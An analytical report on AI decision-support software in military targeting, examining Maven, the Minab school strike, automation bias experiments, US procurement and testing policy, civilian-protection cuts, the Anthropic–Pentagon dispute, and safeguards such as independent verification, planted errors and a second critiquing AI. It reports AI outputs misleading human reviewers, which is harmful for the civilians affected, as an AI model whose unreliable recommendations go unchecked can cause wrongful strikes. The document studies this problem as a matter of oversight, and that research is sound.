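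The public evidence does not settle the dispute. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that the Army wants to use much of the saved time for more targets, and Kraus notes that efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes. But American forces struck 300 to 500 targets a day when Maven could reportedly process 5,000. Aircraft and crews limited the number of strikes, so staff may have had time for more careful review, though there is no public information on whether they used it that way.

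Shorter planning can also improve a decision by letting planners use newer information, even if they have no longer to think. American air planners traditionally work on a 72-hour cycle for each day's flights, and CSET thinks AI could shorten it. If planners could choose targets 24 hours before a strike instead of 72, they would have two more days to learn that a building was occupied. They would lose that benefit if they used the shorter cycle to plan three times as many strikes.

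### Targets with a real deadline

Some targets appear suddenly and leave no time for long review. A mobile missile launcher may stop, fire and drive away within minutes. The Spectator Australia's *Reflections on the first week of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Iran's missile and drone salvos fell by roughly 70 to 85 percent in the first week, largely because of an aggressive hunt for launchers and drone launch sites. An officer who waits to be certain about a launcher may give it time to fire and kill people.

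The case for faster software is strongest when a target will soon move. Suppose a launcher will leave 15 minutes after a drone first films it. If staff need 12 minutes to identify it, find a weapon and send the file to an officer, the officer has three minutes to review it, minus the weapon's travel time. If software does the same work in two minutes, the officer has ten more minutes. The enemy decides how many launchers appear, so commanders cannot simply use the time saved to process more of them. But the officer may still lose those ten minutes if the same staff are busy processing hundreds of less urgent target nominations.

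Officers can also do part of the thinking beforehand. Burak Oktenli argues in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* that militaries should exercise judgement before an operation, when they have time. His model is the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, in which planners chose the targets and weapons in advance. He concedes that most combat cannot be planned this closely. Officers targeting launchers could still decide ahead of time what evidence they need and which roads run too close to houses for a large bomb. They would then have to check only facts they could not have known earlier, such as whether a bus had stopped beside the launcher.

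Oktenli also argues that the data on the Minab school went unchecked because targeting was compressed to seconds. This is hard to reconcile with Caine's account of months and years of planning. Oktenli's warning about coalitions is more persuasive. NATO commanders can use a national "red card" to keep their forces out of a strike that breaks their country's rules, but only if they have time to see the target and the evidence first.

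A deadline can also arise because a target may escape, even if it poses no immediate danger. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is about to leave a compound and is taking part in secret ceasefire talks. An officer who waits might lose the chance to kill him, but a strike would almost certainly end the talks. Software can estimate when the commander will leave, but the officer still has to decide whether killing him is worth ending the talks.

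Sometimes the deadline depends on an identification that nobody has confirmed. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the head of Central Command said his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to develop a pattern of life. They had watched the car closely for about eight hours, but that was too short to learn what an ordinary week looked like for its driver. The threat to the airport was real, but this car was urgent only if it was carrying a bomb, and the analysts needed time to check whether it was.

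## How militaries develop, test and buy these systems

Long before a strike, the officials who write strategies, set budgets, choose tests and sign contracts partly determine how much time and evidence an officer will have, and how free the officer will be to refuse. The United States has published the most detail about these decisions. Most of what its officials must measure is how fast or how widely the military uses AI, and none of the measures described here shows how well people decide.

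### What the American AI strategy measures

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy, a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, launches seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is roughly the targeting cycle, so the strategy applies directly to targeting software.

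| What the memo requires of officials | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Report monthly on how fast the seven projects deploy software and complete operational cycles | Speed |
| Put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of public release | Speed |
| Rank other AI projects by speed and impact | Speed and results |
| Measure each system's usage and "mission impact", and base funding mainly on these figures | Scale and results |
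| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | The model's answers |

The memo does not define "mission impact". The term could include the quality of human decisions, but a headquarters could measure it just by counting strikes. Usage is a poor measure of judgement, because a unit that phones someone who can see the road instead of relying on the software will record less use than a unit that accepts every label. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI also face a funding review, which could discourage commanders from practising without it.

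The word "human" appears once in the memo, in a quotation about "human flourishing". That doesn't show that the Pentagon has abandoned human judgement, which is covered by a separate policy, Directive 3000.09. But officials must report on speed every month, while the memo requires no report on judgement. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for the managers who buy these systems, calls the memo an unambiguous mandate to adopt AI at wartime speed.

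Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech quoted by Air University, he said the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks".

Frequent updates make it harder for officers to learn a system's limits. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every eight weeks, and a unit needs six weeks of use to discover where each one tends to go wrong. Its officers would then know the current model's limits for only two weeks in every eight.

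### The budget for Maven

Maven's funding is growing even faster than its number of users. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million in the 2025 financial year and $240 million in 2026 on the programme that pays for Maven's licences, engineering and cloud computing. It asked Congress for more than $2 billion for 2027 and plans to request over $1.9 billion in each of the next four years.

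More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to Maven. That exceeds the entire ceiling on Palantir's contract, which runs to 2029. When officials raised the ceiling in May 2025, they told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected demand to rise sharply. Demand is a sensible reason to buy more licences, but people may like a tool because it saves them work, even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

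The budget documents also promise "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance. It is unclear whether the tests would include the people who use the system. CSIS reports that in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for its wider plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons. Without such goals, officials have little basis for judging whether Maven has improved anything except speed.

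### Testing the model and testing the people

Testers usually evaluate an image-recognition model on human-labelled pictures that were not in its training data. They count how many objects the model identifies correctly, mislabels or misses. These tests are inexpensive, repeatable and useful for comparing two models, but the results depend heavily on the pictures used. The Ukrainian drone maker Ihor Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

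Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven was roughly 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for analysts. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no figure.

Even a new accuracy figure for Maven alone would not show how accurate analysts are when they use it. With Maven at 60 percent, an analyst who is right 84 percent of the time on her own would fall to 72 percent if she adopted Maven's label in a random half of their disagreements, but would rise above 84 percent if she adopted it only when the label was right.

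Testers have to study people and software together to find out whether people exercise judgement. They could give experienced officers a realistic stream of target nominations in a simulator and plant errors in some of them, such as a school still labelled as a military site, a summary that mentions a radio contact nobody intercepted, or a map with a clinic missing. They would count the errors the officers caught and the sound nominations they rejected. They would then repeat the test at a faster pace, and with a group of officers who worked without the software.

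Such a test can fit within the 30 days that the January strategy allows for putting a new model into service. If one file in 20 contains a planted error, 2,000 files contain 100 errors, which is enough to estimate to within about ten percentage points the share that officers catch. At half an hour per file, the review takes 1,000 hours, or twelve and a half days for ten reviewers working eight hours a day. Testing at other speeds, or with a comparison group, would require more reviewers.

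Officers in a simulator know that nobody will die and may be looking for planted errors, so they would probably catch more errors there than in service. Testers can also plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of. A test in which officers missed many errors would therefore be more informative than one in which they caught most of them.

The Pentagon's operational test office, which checks how equipment performs when used by the troops it is meant for, is the natural organisation to run these tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by roughly half, saying some of its work was redundant.

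### Cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon had started to build some useful checks for another purpose, reducing civilian harm, under a plan of 133 actions adopted in August 2022. Under the plan, the Army revived a school for "red teams", partly to prevent mistaken identification of targets. These groups challenge military plans and look for other explanations of the evidence. The command that runs the most sensitive special operations developed training on cognitive bias and required it before deployment. The plan also called for staff to use standard words for levels of certainty.

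The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials proposed reducing or abolishing much of the programme. Hegseth announced no decision, but much of the work stopped. The Army ended funding for red-team instructors and for a civilian-harm database due to open in October 2025. When the plan's deadline passed that autumn, the department had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives.

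Besides the cuts, DoD OIG blamed slow hiring and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to decide which office was responsible for each action. Most commands still needed standard training on cognitive bias and common rules for positively identifying a target.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Just Security reports seven, which matches the number of civilian staff among the nine.

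The loss of civilian-protection staff at Central Command is harder to judge. Its leaders had asked to keep all 16, according to The Advocate, which drew on ProPublica's reporting. Admiral Cooper later confirmed the cut from ten people to one, but said the other nine still worked on reducing civilian casualties, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths*. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the war with Iran.

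Senators wrote in an April 2026 letter that Hegseth had also reportedly removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets (Office of Senator Luján, 2026). Those specialists could have added independent evidence about civilians to a target's file before it reached the approving officer.

The remaining staff at the centre have used Maven to help develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilians around them. A defence official told The Intercept that it provided a "better layer of protection". The centre also built an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. This could help nine people support many more operations, but the reported result doesn't measure whether the assessments were right.

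The military also collects little evidence about the results of its strikes. In May 2026, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran, Cooper said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation. The monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in which strikes in Iran reportedly harmed civilians. Unless the military investigates more of these reports, it cannot calculate how often its targeting decisions, made with or without AI, are wrong.

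Congress provided $11.6 million for civilian protection in the 2026 financial year, although the Pentagon had proposed cuts, according to Just Security. The Pentagon planned to spend about 20 times as much that year on the programme that funds Maven. The two sums are for different things, but they give an idea of the Pentagon's priorities.

### Who answers for a wrong target

Karen Gibson, a retired general and former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March 2026 that a commander will ultimately be responsible for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer", according to Military Times. This principle establishes who answers for the decision, but not who should have corrected a false record or warned the commander that nobody had checked it.

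The agency that owns a database is responsible for keeping it up to date. The supplier is responsible for how its software processes and displays the data, and for telling users what the software does not check. Commanders are responsible for how they use the result. At Minab, these duties seem to have been unclear in practice, since Palantir said finding deficient intelligence was not its job, but some staff reportedly expected Maven to do it.

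Responsibility becomes harder to assign when several companies' products work together. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which another company's AI detected objects, Maven took in the detections, and AI assistants analysed them. If the first product mistakes a farm truck for a military one and the assistant recommends watching or striking it, the companies that built Maven and the assistant can both say their products worked correctly with the data they received. The January strategy will probably make such combinations more common, because it tells officials to buy systems whose parts they can replace without the main contractor's help.

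New contract guidance makes suppliers responsible for some outputs. In October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers to require that language models be politically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A chatbot that falsely reports nuclear parts on a Chinese ship would seem to break the accuracy rule, but the contractor could take three weeks to respond, which would be too late to help officers preparing to board.

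The guidance may not apply to such a chatbot. It implements a White House memo that exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes that press reports do not make clear how the Pentagon will treat these systems.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

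Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its terms, which the Pentagon had accepted, barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. But the January strategy called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

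When the two sides renegotiated their contract, Anthropic refused to add that language or give up its two restrictions, according to CSIS. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which requires contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results, and by October 2026 it was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, according to The Vanguard USA.

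The main argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments and the law, rather than a company's terms of service, should limit military force. The department also worried about depending on one company. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to other models. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

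Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier knows a great deal about its model's weaknesses, which is a reason to take seriously the limits it sets on the model's use. These limits matter more where the law is unsettled, because permission for "any lawful use" may then cover whatever the Pentagon's own lawyers consider lawful.

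A win for either side would have changed little for an officer reviewing targets. Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons did not prevent a model from ranking targets or drafting legal justifications for a person to approve, and Claude reportedly did both in Maven. "Any lawful use" would also allow both. A contract could restrict decision support, for example by barring a model from drafting a justification without also listing the evidence against the strike. Nothing in CSIS's account suggests that either side proposed such a term.

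### What Congress has done

On 12 March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar letter a few days earlier. If the Pentagon truthfully answered that people had reviewed the target, lawmakers would still not know whether the reviewers had any evidence beyond the old label.

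Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September went further than the letters, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Congress can address such concerns in the annual defence bill. For the 2026 financial year, both armed services committees proposed rules for governing AI and a team to oversee and assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies. Assessing models would not by itself show how well people use them. The Senate committee's definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment", proposed for the 2027 bill, would come closer to showing this because it would require records of why a system selected a target.

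It is uncertain whether that definition will become law. In July the House narrowly passed its version of the 2027 bill, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a combined text in November.

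Existing laws have not prevented the cuts to civilian protection. Congress requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, comply with it and operate the protection centre. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the Pentagon no longer had all the staff and tools it needed to comply fully, and recommended a plan to fix this. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were under way but disagreed that the plan was necessary.

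Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. In July, lawmakers including Crow and Warren (2026) asked Hegseth how many civilian-protection staff remained and whether Central Command had completed its own policy on civilian harm before the war with Iran.

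Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Smith is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As chair, he would have more power to call witnesses and demand documents. But lawmakers also want the Pentagon to buy faster. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which it buys innovative technology.

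### The military's case for speed

American officials answer critics by saying that people still make the final decision and that rivals are not waiting. Hegseth calls military AI a race. Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

The argument about rivals is strong, because an enemy that finds missile batteries faster can destroy them before they fire. Slow testing can also lead to deaths. If certification takes 18 months, troops have to use software with faults that its makers fixed a year ago. The January strategy also calls for gathering operators' feedback within days, which could reveal some errors sooner than a formal test would.

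But this supports frequent updates more than it supports weak testing. Troops could keep using the old model during a two-week test of the new one. Speed also doesn't help a force if it strikes the wrong building. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told DoD OIG that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their usual duties. They also warned that cutting civilian-protection staff and funds increases the risk of failed strikes.

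Nothing in the public record suggests that Maven launches strikes without a person's approval. But an officer who approves every file still makes the final decision, so leaving that decision to a person is no substitute for measuring how many errors officers catch.

### Britain, NATO, China, Israel and Ukraine

Other militaries publish less about how they test and buy decision support, though Britain has one of the clearer policies. Its defence ministry's directive of November 2024 covers military AI in general, including software that only gives advice, and makes named senior officials responsible for its proper use. In 2025 the government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", a network meant to connect sensors and weapons so that forces can strike faster. The network is due in 2027, but the government has announced no comparable target for the quality of human oversight.

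NATO's principles also apply to AI in general and call for reliable systems whose workings people can trace. When NATO bought Maven in 2025, however, its officials emphasised that the purchase had taken only six months and was one of the fastest in the alliance's history.

China's armed forces write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up command as well as weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China said states should keep AI weapons under human control. Outsiders know little about how Chinese officers review a machine's recommendations, so American officials who cite China as a reason to hurry are partly guessing about whether it has gained speed by giving up human checks.

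Israel does not appear to have published a comparable doctrine for its targeting systems. The main official evidence is the military's statement that analysts must examine each target independently, but several of its officers have contradicted this statement.

In Ukraine, every drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator, although Matviyuk also said his company wants to rely on people less and less. These are the accounts of some suppliers, and what units do may differ. Ukrainian units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. The videos give commanders better evidence of what their forces hit than most militaries have, but a crew that watches a suspicious truck and decides not to strike it earns no points.

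## Which safeguards could restore judgement

Researchers have tested few of the proposed safeguards on real targeting work. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, hiring and other civilian tasks. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the experiments were on health care, the largest group, and five were on national security. Doctors get more reliable feedback on their decisions than targeting staff do, so a safeguard that works in a clinic may work less well in targeting.

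The medical results also show that experience alone is a weak safeguard against wrong AI suggestions. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced.

### Recording a view before the software's answer appears

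Under this safeguard, a reviewer first watches the original video without any label or score and writes down what it shows. The software's output then appears, and the reviewer can revise the entry. This helps meet the condition of independent information, because the reviewer interprets the video before the software can influence them. It also lets a force count how often reviewers change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the output.

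The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which studied "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Its 199 participants chose substitute ingredients for food. One design made them decide first and revise afterwards, another made them wait for the advice, and a third showed it only on request. According to Romeo and Conti, people followed wrong advice significantly less with these designs than with designs that simply explained the advice. When the advice was right, people did about equally well with either kind of design.

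Participants liked and trusted the forcing designs less. An army that chooses software by user preference could therefore buy the version that leads to more mistakes.

Results from doctors are more mixed. In an experiment with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, seeing the AI's answer first improved diagnoses overall but made the AI's wrong answers more influential. Doctors who answered first tended to cling to their own view if the AI disagreed and to trust it too much later if it agreed. Answering first also gave little protection to Holbrook and colleagues' participants, who had nothing to check the robot's advice against.

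Forming a view before seeing the AI's output takes a few minutes per file when the evidence is a short video. This safeguard is harder to apply to a summary of 200 intelligence reports, because it would mean reading many of the reports first. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) treated the usefulness of cognitive forcing for AI-written text as an open question.

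### Showing the age, source and conflicts of data

A display could show when somebody last confirmed each label, where the label came from and which records contradict it. Reviewers could then see the system's limits and find independent information. In the case of the Minab school, the age of the imagery alone might have led reviewers to question the label, since the imagery was seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder.

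In one experiment on hiring, 93 people chose job candidates with an AI's help. Those who saw a single matching score spent less time checking than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were no worse. Separate scores therefore seem to encourage checking, but this experiment does not show that they prevent mistakes.

Repairing the databases is the larger task. It is necessary because a new screen cannot display a date that nobody recorded or a warning stored in a system it cannot read. The Decoder reports that the main American target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the current one.

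Reviewers may also stop noticing warnings that appear on nearly every target. In the mid-2010s, some American target data on Syria were 10 or 20 years old. A stricter rule would keep a fixed site off the strike list until someone had confirmed what it was used for within, say, the past year. Staff would then have to check sites before a war, when they have more time.

### Explanations that increase reliance

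Developers often propose that software should explain its recommendations so that users can see its limits, but an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task (*The effects of explanations on automation bias*). The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, although they saved time and often improved accuracy.

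Romeo and Conti's review includes several similar results and one important exception.

| Participants and task | Explanation | Effect on reliance or errors |
|---|---|---|
| 92 radiologists reading breast X-rays | Heatmaps over suspicious areas | Helped only when the AI was right, and tended to increase over-diagnosis when it was wrong |
| 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants | Several kinds | Explanations with little information misled people most when the AI was wrong |
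| 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions | Four kinds | No significant improvement in spotting wrong advice |
| 1,403 people selecting staff | AI advice with explanations | Did not offset the harm from wrong advice, and complex explanations added mental effort |
| 731 people solving mazes | Explanations that were easy to use | Reduced overreliance when the maze was hard |

The radiologists seem to have used the heatmaps as a shortcut, looking at the highlighted areas and neglecting the rest, though the differences between the groups were not significant overall. A box around a truck's cargo bay could similarly lead an officer to miss people standing beside the truck.

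In the maze experiment, an easy explanation made a hard answer less work to check. This is a reason for targeting software to link to the seconds of video in which people load the truck, rather than provide a paragraph about why the truck resembles earlier ammunition carriers. The officer can watch the clip and disagree with the software, while the paragraph mostly offers reasons to agree.

### Verification by people with other evidence

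An independent verifier receives a target's location but not its label, and works from sources that the nominating system did not use. This provides independent information. A second person who reads the same data adds little, as with the scored lists of suspected fighters.

American practice already includes some checks of this kind, such as target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. But vetting is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it before the war with Iran. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign.

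Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people also look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they usually request software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. The comparison therefore depends on someone becoming suspicious, and an old label gives them no reason to be. A force could instead run the comparison on every fixed target first and send any changes to a person.

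Some targeting experts also want targets to be automatically compared with public maps. A search of Iranian business listings showed the Minab school, according to Reuters reporting that Albergotti cites. A force could download maps and listings for the whole country in advance so that individual searches wouldn't reveal its targets.

If verification takes an hour per site, 25 analysts could check 1,000 fixed targets in a 40-hour week. A campaign planned over months has time for this, but an hour is too long to verify a missile launcher that will leave in 15 minutes. The only other evidence available in that time may be a second camera.

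### Planted errors

Supervisors could plant errors in daily work as well as in a simulator, by mixing false nominations with real ones. Airport screening software similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The results would show commanders how well people and software work together, which is part of knowing the system's limits. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people make more automation-bias errors when a system is almost always right.

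If one file in 50 is a planted error, a reviewer who reads 16 files a day sees about six errors in 20 days, too few to show much about that person's ability to catch them. Ten reviewers together see 64, enough to estimate the share they catch to within about 12 percentage points.

None of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review tests this method on targeting staff. At worst, a false target could reach a weapon. The software would have to block planted files from every later step, and staff would have to test that block before using real files. Reviewers may also resent the planted files, or start looking for signs of a test instead of signs that a building is a school.

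### Training and limits on workload

Training is meant to teach reviewers the system's limits, but knowledge of the subject may protect them from its errors more than general knowledge of AI. Among 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those with training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI. In another experiment, giving 40 students relevant information about lending helped them reject wrong predictions about loans. A targeting reviewer might benefit from learning how farmers move grain and how ammunition crews load shells.

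Warnings about AI have had mixed effects. Telling participants in the hiring experiment that the AI could err made them check more. But radiologists made similar decisions whether they had received favourable or unfavourable information about AI. In another study, 160 students supervising simulated unmanned vehicles were not helped by feedback meant to correct their trust. Romeo and Conti recommend that people practise with examples of a system's successes and failures before using it.

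Such training takes experienced staff away from their work, and they have to repeat some of it whenever the model changes. There may also be too few people to train. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, called targeting a withering career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it.

A cap on the number of files per reviewer gives reviewers more time for each file. It can also make it easier for them to refuse, because asking for more evidence does not hold up a growing queue. In an experiment with 40 people, those with less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion stayed closer to it, while more time with the problem before seeing the suggestion led people to trust their own judgement more. The effect was weaker on spatial puzzles, where people resisted the AI's suggestions even under time pressure.

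A cap on reviewers' caseloads works only with a rule that nobody may strike a target without review. Otherwise, commanders could treat the files that reviewers don't reach as approved. The cap also needs an exception for immediate attacks, such as a launcher preparing to fire. If "urgent" includes every target that might move, most vehicles will qualify and the cap will rarely apply. A force that adopts the cap must hire more reviewers or strike fewer targets, and some of the targets it leaves alone will be real threats.

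### Logs that allow later investigation

A useful log records the reviewer's first assessment, exactly what the screen showed next, the software and data versions, the sources the reviewer opened, and the reason for the decision. A log cannot improve the judgement it records, but records from many cases can show a system's limits, and they can protect an officer who refused a target for a good reason.

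War on the Rocks cites the review of the 2021 Kabul drone strike as an example of how militaries learn from mistakes. Investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. They could not do this for a target nomination if nobody could follow how the software produced it.

Logs probably won't make reviewers more careful by reminding them that they are accountable. In the hiring experiment, emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on checking, and Romeo and Conti found no empirical support for accountability as a remedy. Reviewers may instead be tempted to write reasons that will look good in an inquiry. A short form that records their actions automatically would reduce that temptation and save time.

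*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that the United States needs a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would give investigators time to read the logs and find a fault before it affected the next list of targets. It could also halt useful strikes, and an enemy might try to trigger a pause with false reports, so the rule would need a standard of evidence and a limit on which systems had to stop.

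### Bans on scoring people as targets

These safeguards may not be enough for some uses. The clearest candidate for a ban is software like Lavender that scores individuals as suspected fighters. Such a system can produce thousands of names faster than anyone can find separate evidence about them, and a force may never learn which names were wrong. A ban removes a task in which reviewers are unlikely to have independent information, though it does not supply any of the five conditions.

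No experiment has compared strikes with and without such scores, so the case for banning them rests on officers' testimony and the statistical difficulty of identifying members of a rare group. Supporters of scoring can reply that fighters often wear no uniform and that analysts already judge people by their phones and contacts. Without software, analysts might use cruder rules and make more mistakes per person. But they would have to examine people one at a time, which limits how many people a bad rule can affect.

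A ban is also hard to define, because a program that sorts phone calls for an analyst can resemble one that ranks people. A narrower rule would let software suggest whom to investigate but forbid counting its score as evidence that a person is a fighter. Every name would then need support from evidence that did not go into the score. The Red Cross already wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but applying the same reasoning to decision support would be a further step.

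### A second AI that argues against the nomination

War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continuously tests target nominations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The system could look for signs of civilian use, find similar cases that ended badly, or flag targets an ally would object to striking. It could also supply independent information and suggest alternatives in seconds.

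Palantir has reportedly built something close to this since the Minab strike. Hindustan Times reports that a source told Bloomberg that Palantir's new tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The public evidence for the tools is thin, since it comes from one unnamed person. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has also called Bloomberg's account of the strike inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*. The company has a commercial reason to advertise such tools, because its sales pitch now focuses on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

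The main objection is that an AI check built on the same data will share many of the first system's errors. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a second system that catches 60 percent of errors would leave 40. But if half the errors come from false records that both systems accept, it would catch only 30 of the other 50, leaving 70 in all. If it also flags a tenth of the 900 sound nominations, it would raise 90 false alarms. Only one flag in four would then be right, and busy reviewers may soon dismiss them all.

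Giving a second program different data therefore matters more than using a different model. At Minab, a second program with only the official target entry would probably have passed the label too, while one with older images or public listings might have flagged it. Even a program limited to the original file can catch some errors, such as a label that is older than the newest image.

Reviewers may also trust the first system more because a second one exists, much as some staff reportedly counted on Maven to flag stale data. In experiments on finding objects in images, people had more trouble noticing targets that an AI had missed than rejecting its false alarms. Reviewers could therefore assume there are no problems when the second system's screen shows no objections. The screen should list what that system searched and what it had no data on.

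A program told to object to every target will always find an objection, so an objection alone is not evidence that a target is wrong. Its objections should be specific enough to check, for example "a public map shows a school at this address". Military officers may still disregard them. Romeo and Conti discuss studies in which experts, including police officers, accepted AI advice that matched their own view and doubted advice that did not.

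Another design shows similar past cases instead of giving a verdict. In a study with 16 orthopaedists, such software showed past X-rays that supported the doctor's first assessment and others that contradicted it. For the truck near the depot, a targeting system might show three ammunition trucks and three farm trucks filmed from the same height. The officer would compare them and draw the conclusion, but the system needs past cases whose outcome someone has established.

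### Redesigning review, slowing down, or judging the policy

The proposals differ over how much targeting a person can meaningfully review. In the October 2026 War on the Rocks article, Summers argues that militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight and also use AI at full speed. He therefore proposes that they redesign review around AI, agree in advance which judgements stay human, and adjust the limits as the technology improves. He thinks this will almost certainly require governments to trust AI more than they do now.

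His argument is most persuasive for work such as finding precedents or comparing images, which software can do quickly and people can check. It also considers more than legality. In British practice, as he describes it, a legal adviser advises whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser advises whether it should. But he relies on the misleading figure of 86 seconds per decision. Planners often have months for fixed targets, so the present form of review may need more staff and better data rather than machine speed.

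The Red Cross, whose advisers defend "tactical patience", puts more weight on restricting and slowing the use of software. This gives people time and keeps alternatives open, and it does not depend on a second AI working well, but an enemy may exploit the delay.

Another view is that people should judge the policy rather than each strike. They would set the permitted target types and area, the required evidence and the acceptable civilian harm, and software would apply those limits to individual cases. Burak Oktenli's argument for exercising judgement before an operation partly supports this view. Policies already have large effects, as Israel's rules on civilian deaths did, and senior officers can debate a policy for weeks, while someone reviewing a strike has minutes.

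Judging only the policy has two serious problems. *Palantalk* points out that the American Law of War Manual says the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons". The duty to verify also applies to each attack, so a general who approved a rule for trucks near depots in March has not verified the cargo of a truck in June.

The other problem is evidence, because people can judge a policy responsibly only if they know its results. If investigators examined 100 strikes and found no wrong targets, the true error rate could still be 2 percent, since at that rate 100 strikes would include no wrong targets about 13 percent of the time. Over 13,500 strikes, roughly the number in the American campaign against Iran, a 2 percent error rate would mean 270 wrong targets.

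Even a complete count can be hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner and Backbone) reports that Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces, with at least 25 civilian deaths, in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 strikes, with at least 79 deaths, in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. But the United States also loosened its targeting rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes in the same period, so these figures cannot isolate Maven's effect.

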